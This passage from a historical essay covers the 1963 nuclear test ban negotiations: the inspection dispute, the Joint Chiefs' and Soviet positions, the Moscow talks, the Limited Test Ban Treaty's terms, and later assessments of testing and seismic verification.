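The administration's own experts gave Hosmer better material than that. At six days of hearings before the Joint Committee in early March, Carl Romney said that the proposed seismic network would generally miss explosions below one kiloton in granite. The limit was two to six kilotons in tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash, and 20 kilotons in alluvium, which is loose sediment. These limits applied to ordinary buried bombs, and decoupling could weaken a signal by a factor then estimated at 200 or more. Scientists from Project Vela said that inspectors would have some chance of identifying an explosion, but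 could not say how large. They admitted that a careful violator could probably avoid leaving proof, and they had never tested their inspection methods in a field exercise.

This testimony weakened the case for seven inspections as much as the case for three. The administration replied that a violator could not count on going undetected, and that American intelligence would help inspectors choose where to look. Both arguments were reasonable, but senators who accepted them had to trust a deterrent whose strength nobody could measure.

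### The Joint Chiefs and the laboratories

Burr and Montford judge that a treaty would have been doomed if the Joint Chiefs had testified against it. The Chiefs opposed the proposed ban in April 1963, and on the 17th their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, told Kennedy's senior advisers that it was not in the national interest. According to McCone's account of the meeting, the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), McNamara spoke in favor of a ban, Rusk seemed lukewarm, and McCone, Seaborg and Kennedy's security adviser McGeorge Bundy did not commit themselves either way.

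The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) gave their reasons in a memorandum to McNamara three days later. One was that they believed the Soviet Union could secretly set off explosions too small for the network to detect, and use them to develop battlefield weapons and warheads for shooting down missiles. They doubted that Moscow would accept any control system that could prevent this, so they opposed any treaty without a threshold below which the United States could also test legally.

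That was an objection to weak verification, but more inspections would not have resolved it, because such small explosions might produce no signal for inspectors to investigate. They proposed legalising the small tests, so that a country that obeyed the treaty would lose nothing if the other side carried them out.

The rest of their case had little to do with cheating. The Chiefs wrote that they did not oppose the idea of a fully effective ban, but in the same memorandum they said that the United States could achieve or keep superiority in every area of nuclear weapons technology "only through an energetic test program in all environments." Even a perfectly enforced ban would have ended that program. They also complained of the Soviet lead in very large bombs, an objection that no number of inspections could answer. On 2 July, McCone (1963) similarly wrote in *Draft Memorandum From Director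 of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense* that a ban would preserve the Soviet lead in weapons of 13 to 100 megatons.

Some of the Chiefs' complaints were about negotiable terms. When they reviewed the Western proposal in June, they said that seven inspections would not be a reasonable deterrent, given the number of suspicious events expected in the Soviet Union. They also thought the search area was too small and the conditions for starting an inspection were too strict, and they disliked depending on the host country for transport. The Western governments had just cut the search area and agreed to use Soviet aircraft, partly to make inspections easier for Moscow to accept, but those concessions made it harder to win the Pentagon's support for the treaty.

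The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) repeated their finding that a comprehensive ban was incompatible with national security if it had neither a threshold for legal tests nor adequate on-site verification.

The weapons laboratories had been asking for more tests since well before the dispute over seven or three inspections. Burr and Montford's documents show the laboratories' directors pressing for atmospheric tests in October 1961. That same month, Teller and a group of Air Force advisers suggested looking into bombs of up to 1,000 megatons, about seventeen times the yield of the largest bomb the Soviet Union ever exploded. In June 1963, Rusk said that Teller was not "talking as a technical man" about the test ban. Teller may have sincerely believed that Moscow would cheat, but even a treaty that made cheating impossible would have stopped the work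 he wanted to do.

The administration could offer the laboratories a plan, drawn up by the Atomic Energy Commission in February, to keep them strong under a ban. It allowed some very small nuclear experiments and kept test sites ready in case the treaty broke down. The ready sites addressed one real worry, since in 1961 the Soviet Union had been ready to resume testing and the United States had not. But the plan could not include regular underground tests, which the Chiefs later made a condition of supporting the limited treaty.

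Kennedy might have tried to overrule the Chiefs. According to another record of the April meeting, Taylor said he did not intend to dispute decisions the president had already made. But senators would probably have noticed if Kennedy had overruled them. When Taylor testified in favour of the limited treaty that August, Time reported that some senators still worried that the Chiefs had given way to civilian pressure.

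Church thought the number of inspections was irrelevant to many in Washington. He told the Harvard students that many senators opposed a ban because they believed further tests might produce a decisive breakthrough. Wiesner later wrote that, during the hearings on the limited treaty, he had often wondered whether the Senate would have accepted a comprehensive treaty with any number of inspections. His doubt was convenient for an administration accused of having asked for too many, but the Chiefs' memoranda support it. Dodd and Hosmer, however, plainly cared about the terms. We cannot tell how many of Clark's 43 doubtful senators agreed with Dodd and how many wanted to keep testing whatever the terms.

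### Khrushchev's colleagues

Much less is known about Moscow. The main evidence of opposition there is Khrushchev's complaint to Norman Cousins in April 1963 that he could not ask his colleagues for a second concession.

On 6 March he had already told the British ambassador, Humphrey Trevelyan, that he "would add not a single one." Burr and Montford suggest that spying was especially on his mind because the KGB had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had been passing secrets about the country's strategic position to the West. That is plausible, but the Soviet limit of three inspections was much older than the Penkovsky case.

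There is some evidence of pressure from the Soviet armed forces, but it concerns testing, not inspectors. In the summer of 1961 Khrushchev told John McCloy, then Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that Soviet scientists and military leaders were urging him to test a 100-megaton bomb. That winter, according to the Office of the Historian, Tsarapkin said his country had resumed testing because the United States was ahead and could not be allowed to stay ahead. If Soviet generals believed this, some of them may have opposed a comprehensive ban for the same reason as the American Chiefs, and a lower number of inspections would not have satisfied them. The long Soviet test series of 1961 and 1962 may have made them more willing to accept a ban. There is no evidence of what they thought about a fourth or fifth inspection.

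The evidence is weak because so much of it comes from Khrushchev, speaking to foreigners he was bargaining with. A negotiator gains by saying that his colleagues will not let him concede more. Kennedy's side made the same argument about the Senate, but Soviet diplomats could check it by reading the newspapers, while nobody in Washington could read the minutes of the Council of Ministers. Historians working from Western files have not had much better evidence. The 65 documents in Burr and Montford's collection are all American, and Jacobson and Stein name no Soviet official among the people they interviewed.

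Khrushchev had told Cousins that he wanted a deal but had used up his influence with his colleagues. In his memoirs, after he had fallen from power, he said instead that he himself had feared inspectors would find the country "in a relatively weak position."

Whether a compromise was possible depends on why Khrushchev resisted more inspections. If his colleagues were the obstacle, a proposal from the neutral countries or a total number of inspections spread over seven years might have helped him save face. If he was afraid of what foreigners would see, presenting the deal differently would have helped little. He would have needed stronger forces, or inspections so restricted that visitors saw almost nothing.

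The memoir is in one way the better evidence, because Khrushchev no longer had anything to gain in the negotiations and the admission was embarrassing for a former Soviet leader. But its explanation fits 1963 imperfectly. Penkovsky had already told the West a good deal about Soviet weakness, and as early as September 1961 American staff officers were saying that Khrushchev must know they could knock Russia "off the map." Inspectors would have confirmed what Washington largely believed. Fear of exposure also doesn't explain why three visits were tolerable and five were not, especially when the inspectors would have flown behind screened windows. Most likely Khrushchev disliked all inspections, accepted a few to get a treaty, and then found it humiliating to agree to more. The memoir and his complaint to Cousins can both be partly true.

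### The quarrel with China

Moscow's quarrel with China, which is much better documented than the debates among Soviet leaders, gave Khrushchev reasons both for and against a test ban. The Soviet Union had stopped helping the Chinese nuclear programme and had withdrawn its advisers from China in 1960. One reason for a ban was that it would put pressure on China to give up its bomb, or at least isolate China if it went ahead.

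The dispute with China also gave Khrushchev a reason to avoid being seen making concessions for a test ban. The Chinese leaders objected to his dealings with the West, and he told Cousins that they would use another concession against him. The Soviet Central Committee was due to meet on 18 June, and Soviet and Chinese delegations were to discuss their ideological differences in July. If Khrushchev had agreed to five inspections in the spring, he would have had to defend American and British inspectors on Soviet soil at both meetings.

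Khrushchev could not even have promised that admitting inspectors would end Chinese testing. Ray Cline of the CIA wrote in October 1962 that Moscow was unlikely to have enough leverage to change China's plans. A treaty without inspectors would have isolated China just as well, without exposing Soviet secrets. The quarrel with China therefore made some kind of test ban more attractive to Khrushchev, but it did not make a fourth inspection any easier to accept.

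### Could a compromise have been ratified?

With seven inspections, Kennedy was at least ten votes short. If he had signed a treaty with five, which he was privately ready to consider, he would probably have started further behind. He could have hoped to win the missing votes by campaigning for a finished agreement. Such a campaign succeeded for the limited treaty that September, but by then the Chiefs supported him because underground testing would continue.

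He might have gained more by bringing back the threshold, which would have allowed small underground tests. That would have met the Chiefs' strongest objection about cheating and given the laboratories work. Such a treaty might have won more votes with five inspections than a complete ban would have with seven. But it would no longer have been a comprehensive ban, and in 1960 the Soviet Union had accepted a threshold only if everyone also stopped the smaller tests.

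The US Senate was therefore unlikely to approve a comprehensive treaty with five or six inspections in 1963, and very unlikely to approve one with four. The evidence on the Soviet side is less conclusive. Every statement Khrushchev made that spring points to a limit of three or fewer, but a few men could have changed that limit quickly, and we do not know how close they came to doing so.

The trouble in the Senate may also have made Khrushchev less willing to try. Jacobson and Stein say nobody can know how much it influenced him, but critics had been speaking publicly since January, and Clark published his count in June. Khrushchev had offered inspections to satisfy the Senate. If he had forced his colleagues to accept a fifth or sixth and the Senate had then rejected the treaty, he would have conceded the principle, angered the Chinese and received nothing in return.

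## The Moscow talks of July 1963 and the treaty without underground tests

A ban that left out underground tests would need no inspectors, and American officials had considered one since the start of the dispute. In January 1959, soon after the HARDTACK figures upset the Geneva talks, John McCone, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, to ban only atmospheric tests. Underground testing would continue until the two sides had agreed how to police a ban on it. Dulles answered that this was politically impossible, because Moscow could break off the talks and leave Washington with all the blame. According to Burr and Montford, Macmillan raised a different objection that March, telling the Americans that allowing any tests would leave a loophole for countries that wanted their own bomb.

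Eisenhower made the offer anyway in April 1959, and four more versions of a limited ban followed.

| Date | Proposed by | Environments covered | Underground tests | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 1959 | Eisenhower | Atmosphere, up to 50 kilometres | Legal while talks on a wider ban went on | Khrushchev refused |
| 3 September 1961 | Kennedy and Macmillan | Atmosphere | Legal | Khrushchev refused on 9 September |
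| 28 November 1961 | Soviet Union | Atmosphere, outer space, under water | Moratorium that nobody would check | The West refused |
| 27 August 1962 | United States and Britain | Atmosphere, outer space, under water | Legal | Soviet Union refused |
| 2 July 1963 | Khrushchev | Atmosphere, outer space, under water | Legal | The West accepted |

In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed much the same treaty that his government had rejected ten months earlier. Burr and Montford attribute the August 1962 refusal to the Soviet objection to foreign inspectors and control posts, but the draft of the limited treaty required neither. Moscow more likely refused because it still wanted a moratorium on underground tests, which Khrushchev had assumed in his letter of September 1962 and the West would not accept.

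By then the limited ban had support in Washington from more than just opponents of arms control. In July 1962 McNamara advised Kennedy that even a comprehensive ban would probably favour the United States, which was ahead in many kinds of weapon. He wrote that a ban on atmospheric tests alone would let the United States keep testing underground without any worry about Soviet cheating. Kennedy's advisers began to call the limited ban their "fall-back position".

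### From Washington to East Berlin

Macmillan had been pressing Kennedy to approach Khrushchev personally since they met in Bermuda in December 1961. In April 1963 the British started an exchange of letters that led to a joint proposal for high-level talks. The proposal reached Khrushchev on 31 May, and he agreed on 8 June.

Kennedy announced the talks two days later in a speech at American University in Washington. Norman Cousins, just back from seeing Khrushchev, had written to Kennedy on 30 April that a speech about peace might influence Soviet policy. In the speech, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to peace, the Soviet Union and the Cold War. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, he still described the aim of the talks as a comprehensive ban. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other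 countries did not. Some officials had wanted him to suspend underground tests as well, but he refused.

On the same day Harold Wilson, the leader of the British Labour Party, told reporters in Moscow about a three-hour interview with Khrushchev. Wilson thought the prospects of a comprehensive ban were poor and those of a partial one fairly good. Jacobson and Stein report that Khrushchev had apparently implied that his offer of two or three inspections no longer stood. Khrushchev was therefore already moving towards a limited ban before he could have reacted to Kennedy's speech. The speech did please him, and according to the State Department he later told Harriman that it was the best by any president since Roosevelt.

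Khrushchev made the change public in East Berlin on 2 July. He accused the West of wanting inspections for "intelligence purposes" and called for a ban in the three environments that did not need inspections. He also asked for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. American analysts could not tell whether he would insist on both at once.

We can only infer his reasons. The CIA told the Joint Chiefs at the end of July that he wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, put pressure on China, and ease tension in Europe so that he could cut defence spending. The Soviet foreign minister's wife was blunter, telling the American ambassador at a reception that the treaty would be a way to call China to account when it tested its first bomb. A limited treaty could achieve most of these aims without any foreign inspectors. It was also easier to get, since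 the West had been offering one for almost a year and 34 senators had just sponsored a resolution supporting it.

### Harriman's instructions

Kennedy chose Averell Harriman to lead the American delegation. Harriman was an under secretary of state and had been ambassador in Moscow during the Second World War. Lord Hailsham, the science minister, led the British delegation. Kennedy had more confidence in Harriman than in Hailsham and arranged for Harriman to take the lead.

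On 14 June Kennedy's senior advisers decided, over the Joint Chiefs' dissent, that a comprehensive ban was still the first objective. Two weeks later the Americans and the British agreed to begin with the comprehensive ban, at first without naming a number of inspections. They would stress the principle of inspection and offer safeguards against spying. If that failed, they would seek a ban in three environments with no restriction on underground tests.

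On 20 June, Foster had suggested a compromise between a limited and a full ban, which would have set a quota for underground tests and banned all others. Ormsby-Gore doubted that the Soviet side would consider it, and officials discussed it only briefly at the White House on 9 July. The quota would have slowed testing, but it would not have settled the argument over inspectors, because a government that had used up its quota could have tried to pass off an extra test as an earthquake, just as under a full ban.

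Harriman's final instructions were to seek "the most comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty possible" within existing guidelines (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). If he could not get a full ban, he had wide discretion to conclude a limited one. At the meeting on 9 July, Rusk wanted Harriman to be able to do so on the spot. When General Taylor questioned whether even an atmospheric ban was worth having, Kennedy told him the matter was settled. Harriman was also to keep the non-aggression pact separate from the test ban and to find out whether Moscow would act with Washington against the Chinese nuclear programme.

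### One afternoon in the Kremlin

The delegations arrived on 14 July, and Khrushchev presided over the first meeting the next day, according to the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963). The meeting lasted three hours and twenty minutes, and Harriman recorded it in detail in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*.

Harriman began by handing Khrushchev a letter from Kennedy. Khrushchev thanked him and remarked that, "to use President's words," there seemed to be no particular difficulty about a ban in three environments if they could not agree on a comprehensive one. The letter had given him the Western fallback in writing before anyone had discussed inspections. Harriman lost little by this, since Khrushchev had already asked for a three-environment ban in Berlin, but it left Khrushchev no reason to make concessions for a treaty with inspections.

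Khrushchev then said that the Soviet Union would not agree to any inspections, not even the two or three it had accepted before. He still accepted black boxes and would still sign a comprehensive ban without inspectors. He said the question of inspection was out of date, and the number of visits and the rules for them no longer mattered.

Harriman replied that Kennedy wanted a ban covering all four environments, and that American scientists still advised that such a ban required inspection. Two American and two British scientists had come to Moscow, and he suggested that they meet their Soviet colleagues, who might have a new method of identifying underground events. He added that he saw no use in arguing the point, and that Kennedy would accept the limited ban as a first step. Hailsham agreed, but asked for a joint research programme using each country's own instruments. Khrushchev saw no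 need for it. He said the scientists would have nothing concrete to discuss if the talks covered only three environments.

Khrushchev did not believe the American promise that inspectors would not spy. He compared it to a cat's promise to eat the mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman said the cat would behave if Khrushchev kept someone in the room, which was the argument for using Soviet escorts and aircraft on inspections. Khrushchev answered that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as that person looked away.

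The comprehensive ban got no further. Khrushchev handed out a Soviet draft of the limited treaty that afternoon, and Harriman gave him copies of the Western draft of August 1962. Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation, later told Kimball and Boese that the Americans had tried to telephone the Soviet geophysicists they knew who were experts on underground tests, but nobody answered.

Nobody on the Western side named a number of inspections that day. Harriman did not offer five or ask whether Khrushchev would go back to three if the West accepted it. Khrushchev would very probably have refused, since he said he would not agree to even one. But by July he could have a treaty without admitting inspectors, so his answer is poor evidence of what he would have accepted in February, when he had not yet proposed the limited ban himself.

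### Ten days of drafting

Foreign Minister Gromyko took over for the Soviet side. Harriman records in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* that on 16 July the Western delegations proposed going through the two drafts article by article and leaving the preamble until last. None of the remaining disputes concerned verification.

- **France.** The Soviet draft named France as a party, although it had no delegation in Moscow. Harriman and Hailsham objected that they could not bind an absent ally. Khrushchev dropped the reference at the first meeting but reserved his position in case the French stayed out.
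- **Peaceful explosions.** The American draft allowed nuclear explosions for civil engineering. Khrushchev thought that world opinion would not understand the exception, and the Americans gave it up. The final text bans "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, White House officials worried that opponents of the treaty would misconstrue the phrase.
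- **Withdrawal.** Washington needed an exit clause to win over the Senate. Harriman wanted to tie it to nuclear explosions by others, with China in mind. Gromyko would not mention explosions, perhaps because that would imply that Moscow was answerable for China. They settled on "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty."
- **The preamble.** Gromyko disliked American wording that linked disarmament to international peacekeeping. The State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17* records that the negotiators sent the passage to a drafting committee, with instructions to keep the language simple.
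- **The non-aggression pact.** Gromyko kept returning to it, and hinted that the optimism of the daily communiqués would depend on it, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. Harriman and Hailsham said that they had to consult their allies, and the subject ended up in the final communiqué instead of the treaty.

According to the State Department, Harriman had concluded from the first meeting that Khrushchev would sign without the pact. Harriman made no progress on China. Khrushchev said that exploding a bomb was different from producing weapons, and he would not discuss what might happen in other countries.

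The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August. The governments had spent nearly five years negotiating a comprehensive ban, but they agreed on a text in ten days once they left underground tests out of the treaty.

### What the treaty bans

Each party agrees not to carry out a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water anywhere it controls. It also agrees not to encourage or take part in anyone else's. The treaty has no time limit, any country may join, and a party may leave on three months' notice. In June the Joint Chiefs had asked for no more than 60 days' notice in the comprehensive treaty.

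Underground tests are legal under the treaty only because Article I does not forbid them, and it makes one exception. A party may not set off an explosion in "any other environment" if it "causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits of the State" responsible. A leak from a test shaft is therefore a breach only if debris crosses the border, but in that case the size of the bomb does not matter. The treaty sets no minimum amount of debris, so a strict reader could object to any trace that an instrument picked up.

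The rule suits a treaty without inspectors, because other countries can check it by sampling the air on their own side of the border, without having to prove what happened at the test site. The rule also favours large countries, whose debris has to travel further to reach a border.

The treaty provides no other means of verification, such as a control organisation, control posts, black boxes or inspections. Each government relies on its own monitoring from outside the other's territory, which negotiators later called national technical means. In August 1963 Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, reviewed plans for new American monitoring stations in Scandinavia, East Asia and the Southern Hemisphere, and argued for satellites to watch for tests in space.

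Monitoring of this kind was imperfect. McNamara recalled forty years later that military critics had warned of Soviet tests behind the moon. Washington had sensible reasons for accepting this risk in space after refusing a comparable one underground. A test in space would be expensive and awkward, and because governments could now legally test new warheads underground at home, they were less tempted to cheat elsewhere.

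Leaving out underground tests also removed the inspection dispute. The parties no longer had to agree how many earthquakes looked like bombs, how large an area a team could search or whether the host could turn it away, because underground explosions would not violate the treaty. In return, they let each other keep testing in the one environment where they had been unable to agree on how to police a ban. In the preamble, they said only that they sought to end all tests "for all time" and would continue negotiating.

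### The price of 80 votes

Kennedy presented the treaty on television on 26 July as a first step. He said it would ease tension, end the fallout from the signatories' tests, help keep other countries from acquiring the bomb and strengthen American security. He thought he needed strong public support to get it through the Senate, and he also needed the backing of the Joint Chiefs.

The Chiefs gave their verdict on 12 August. They still saw disadvantages. They believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons, which nobody could easily test underground, and they feared that "euphoria" would make the West less vigilant. But they thought that the treaty would deepen the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing and help to stabilise world politics, and they judged that four safeguards would make the risks acceptable:

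1. an "aggressive" programme of underground tests;
2. strong weapons laboratories, to keep the technology advancing;
3. readiness to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it;
4. better monitoring of nuclear activity abroad.

Only the fourth safeguard concerned detecting Soviet violations. For the third, the government kept ships, aircraft and staff ready for atmospheric tests until 1993, which cost $1.6 billion to $3 billion in total. Kaysen later said that the Chiefs had charged a "high price" for their support. Kennedy could have promised the last three safeguards under a comprehensive ban, and the Atomic Energy Commission's plan of February had included many of the same measures. He could not have promised the first, which was to continue underground testing. The treaty's exemption for underground tests allowed Khrushchev to avoid inspectors and the American military to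 carry out the tests it wanted.

McNamara used the same point to win support for the treaty abroad. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, was angry that nobody had consulted him, and McNamara told him that the treaty would leave the United States with nuclear technology the Soviet Union could never match. Kennedy hinted to President de Gaulle of France that American help might make French tests in the three environments unnecessary, but de Gaulle refused to sign, and so did China.

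On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than the two-thirds it needed. In May, Senator Clark had expected a comprehensive ban to get at most 57 votes, but the treaty senators voted on in September was already signed, popular and supported by the Joint Chiefs. It came into force on 10 October.

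## Was a comprehensive ban with few inspections worth more?

The limited treaty let the superpowers keep developing weapons through underground tests, and critics came to see it as a missed opportunity. Science for Peace's *84.30 Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (1984), a short article from a Canadian campaign group, lists weapons that a full ban might have held back: small battlefield warheads, neutron bombs, and missiles carrying several warheads each. The critics are right only if a full ban would have prevented more weapons development than cheating allowed, and would have lasted long enough to matter. To test this, suppose that Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on three to five inspections a year and that the Senate had approved the treaty, though both were unlikely.

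Ending the fallout from American and Soviet tests was worth a good deal. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study that tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. But either treaty would have ended this fallout, so the extra value of a comprehensive ban had to come from stopping underground tests.

### The tests that followed

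The U.S. Department of Energy's official list, *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015), gives a total for every year. The *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*, on a Columbia University website, provides Soviet statistics that draw on an official Russian publication. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* covers the other countries.

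| Country | First test | Underground tests from 1964 on |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 494 |
| Britain | 1952 | 22 |
| France | 1960 | about 155 |
| China | 1964 | 22 |
| India | 1974 | 3 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 2 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 6 |

The total is nearly 1,400. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 in the three decades after the talks failed, or about one a week. But that is close to the number of underground tests ever carried out, which includes 132 American tests before 1964. Even on the lower figure, about two-thirds of all American and Soviet tests took place after the treaty.

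The journalist I. F. Stone made a stronger claim in The New York Review of Books in 1970. The Atomic Energy Commission had told him by telephone that the United States had announced 98 tests before the treaty and 210 since. The full list, including unannounced tests, has 343 American tests up to the end of 1963 and 275 in the next six years, so the total did not double after the treaty. The pace did rise, from an average of about 24 tests a year between 1951 and 1958 to 46 a year between 1964 and 1969, though the United States had carried out 96 in 1962 alone.

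The explosions also got smaller. The underground tests at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, released about 10.8 megatons in total between 1964 and 1989, less than the 15 megatons BRAVO released in a single explosion. The treaty ended tests of the very largest bombs, but weapon designers had already mostly lost interest in those.

### What the testing was for

Of the 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk, 230 were meant to improve weapons and 34 to study their effects. Most of the rest concerned accidents, basic research and explosives for civil engineering. Richards and Zavales quote Donald Kerr, a former director of Los Alamos, who called testing "intimately intertwined with the design of nuclear weapon systems."

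The most important result was a lighter warhead. A missile can lift only a certain weight, so if designers get the same yield from a lighter bomb, one missile can carry several and aim each at a different target. In 1970 Stone expected such warheads to triple the striking power of the Minuteman missile and increase that of the submarine-launched Poseidon tenfold. He credited underground testing with these weapons, the warheads of anti-missile missiles, and the decoys and other devices meant to get past those missiles. Robert McNamara had described much of this programme to the Senate in August 1963, while asking it to approve the limited treaty.

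It is harder to say how much of the arms race a ban would have prevented. McNamara also told the senators that the United States would go from more than 500 long-range missiles to over 1,700 by 1966. The administration had set that goal in 1961, and it could have built most of those missiles with warheads it already had. McNamara said that American designers could produce a bomb of 50 to 60 megatons for the B-52 without another test. In his 1986 interview for the television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Wiesner said that the United States could have built every essential weapon in its 1962 tests without them, "maybe a little less efficiently."

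A ban would therefore have done little to limit the number of missiles, but more to limit what each could carry. Multiple warheads are the strongest argument for a ban, because they depended on getting more yield out of less weight. Even then, engineers might have made do with the smaller warheads of 1963, with some loss of yield or range.

The effect on other countries is also uncertain. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By the end of that decade, only six had openly tested one. According to the Arms Control Association, independent experts have strong evidence of a seventh and think Israel probably carried out an atmospheric test in 1979 with South African help. The spread Kennedy feared did not happen, even without a comprehensive ban.

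India is the case where a comprehensive ban might have made a difference. It had joined the limited treaty, which allowed its underground test of 1974. A comprehensive ban might have forbidden that test, but India called it a peaceful explosion, and the American draft of August 1962 made an allowance for peaceful explosions. The United States would first have had to remove that allowance to rule out India's test.

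### The regrets of the participants

When Kennedy's senior advisers met on 17 April 1963, McNamara accepted that the proposed ban carried some risk from Soviet cheating but argued that the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty. He was right to compare the two risks. The Joint Chiefs asked whether the Soviet Union could gain by cheating, which it obviously could, while McNamara asked whether it would gain more by cheating than by testing freely.

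He had told Kennedy the previous July that a ban would favour the United States because it was ahead. He was more cautious about how far a ban would limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In a February 1963 memorandum he called a comprehensive ban necessary for this but not sufficient. He expected international pressure and the cost of a weapons programme to deter many countries in any case.

McNamara still held this view when he defended the limited treaty. He told the Senate that confining Soviet tests underground would slow Soviet progress and prolong the American lead, and that a properly inspected comprehensive ban would do so "still better." He did not tell the senators whether a ban with three inspections would have counted as "properly inspected."

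Wiesner recalled that Kennedy was very disappointed not to get the full ban. The limited treaty had done something important for public health, he said, but nothing to stop the arms race. After the treaty was signed, Kennedy travelled around the country and found far more enthusiasm for it than he had expected. According to Wiesner, he came back thinking he would probably have fought harder for a comprehensive ban had he known. Wiesner also said underground testing had proved more effective than open-air testing, although people had expected it mainly to be more expensive.

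Wiesner's regret is no surprise, since he had favoured a ban all along. Glenn Seaborg's is more significant because, as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, he was responsible for the weapons laboratories, and he had not committed himself at the April meeting. *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, his book, ends with a plea for a comprehensive ban and the words "The hour is late." But he was by then arguing for a future treaty, and he could have wanted one without believing that the terms on offer in 1963 were good enough.

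### Why the fears of 1959 proved exaggerated

Carl Romney had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China to be mistaken for five-kiloton explosions, but there turned out to be hardly any. Two of his errors explain much of the difference.

One was in the formula for converting yield into magnitude. Romney's gave a five-kiloton explosion a magnitude of about 4.4. Seismologists later worked out a formula for Balapan, part of the Semipalatinsk site, where hard rock transmits the waves well:

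m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y.

For five kilotons this gives almost 5.0. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each whole step down in magnitude, so a difference of 0.6 means about a quarter as many earthquakes of the relevant size. Romney had also assumed 2.7 times too many earthquakes overall. Together the two corrections reduce his estimate by a factor of about ten, to between 10 and 50 a year.

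Better instruments and methods dealt with the rest. Romney thought the proposed network could reliably detect events only down to a magnitude of 4 to 4.5. Richards and Zavales put the modern limit for a sparser network at 3 to 3.5. The negotiators had also considered almost only the P-wave for telling a bomb from an earthquake. Seismologists later used the slower waves that travel along the Earth's surface. A shallow earthquake produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion with a P-wave of the same size, so analysts no longer had to depend on reading the first faint movement of the ground.

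Much of this progress came quickly. Before 1960 the American government spent only about $0.7 million a year on pure seismology. Project Vela then paid for a worldwide network of about 125 stations with standard instruments. By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the international network. They estimate that monitoring would have been about ten times better with that network.

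In 1973 Senator Edmund Muskie said in the Congressional Record that on-site inspections "add very little" to verification, and that seismologists could reliably identify explosions of a few kilotons without them. Sykes and Evernden (1982) argued in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* that seismic networks could monitor a total ban even if a violator took extreme measures to hide small explosions. But they conceded that in 1963 it may have been debatable whether anyone could verify a ban on explosions above about one kiloton.

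These findings are an imperfect basis for judging the missed treaty, because seismologists learned how well their methods worked by recording hundreds of underground nuclear explosions that a comprehensive ban would have prevented. Under a ban they would have had better data of other kinds, since the Soviet Union had offered to exchange records from its own stations and to accept black boxes. But with fewer known explosions to compare with earthquakes, confidence in the methods might have grown more slowly.

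### What a cheat could have gained

The Soviet test record can be used to check what Western instruments would have missed. Of the 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk, the *General Summary* lists 61 (18 percent) that Western networks had not detected and documented in the open literature. Of those 61, 15 yielded less than a ton of TNT, and another 12 took place at almost the same moment as a larger explosion, whose waves covered theirs. A government publicly obeying a ban would have no larger explosion to mask a secret test. Excluding both groups leaves 34 tests, or one in ten of the 340, all below 20 kilotons.

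The Russian publication gives most yields only as a range. It gives exact yields for 27 of the Semipalatinsk explosions, and only one of those, at 0.23 kilotons, is on the undetected list. This agrees well with the Balapan formula, in which a magnitude of 4 corresponds to about a quarter of a kiloton. So an ordinary test of a kiloton or more at that site would probably have been noticed. The secret American monitoring system may also have detected explosions that are not recorded in the open literature.

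A determined violator would have tested elsewhere, in softer ground. Romney thought the network would miss explosions of up to 20 kilotons in loose sediment, but such ground often collapses above a test. At Yucca Flat in Nevada, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, the cavity left by an explosion collapsed all the way to the surface more than half the time, leaving a crater that satellites could have photographed.

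Decoupling remained the most worrying method. In 1959 the physicist Robert Bacher told senior officials that a ten-kiloton explosion would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres, equivalent to a sphere about 125 metres across, which he thought would cost $2 million to $4 million. The volume grows in proportion to the yield, so 100 kilotons would need a sphere about 270 metres across. Engineers could in principle use water to dissolve a cavity that large out of a salt dome, and Harold Brown, who advised the American delegation in Geneva, wrote that December that the method looked "much easier than had been thought." But the American project to dig a cavity for a tenth of a kiloton had stalled, which suggested it was not so easy. A secret cavity for several kilotons was conceivable, but a series of them would have been a very large project to hide.

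Small tests would have had some military value. They could help with battlefield weapons and anti-missile warheads, as the Joint Chiefs feared. They might also help with larger bombs, since a hydrogen bomb needs a much smaller fission explosion to set it off. In 1958, however, Hans Bethe's panel judged that the Soviet Union could not significantly improve its weapons, except those of small yield, through secret tests without a great risk of detection. Later that year, Bethe told the State Department that the United States already had weapons of "every type in every yield."

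McNamara's comparison can be put in numbers. One column shows what would have happened if the Soviet Union had cheated as steadily as it dared, with five small tests a year from 1964 to 1968, while the United States obeyed the ban. Five tests a year is a generous assumption. The other column shows what actually happened.

| 1964 to 1968 | Ban with Soviet cheating | Open underground testing |
|---|---|---|
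| Soviet tests | 25 | 75 |
| American tests | 0 | 229 |
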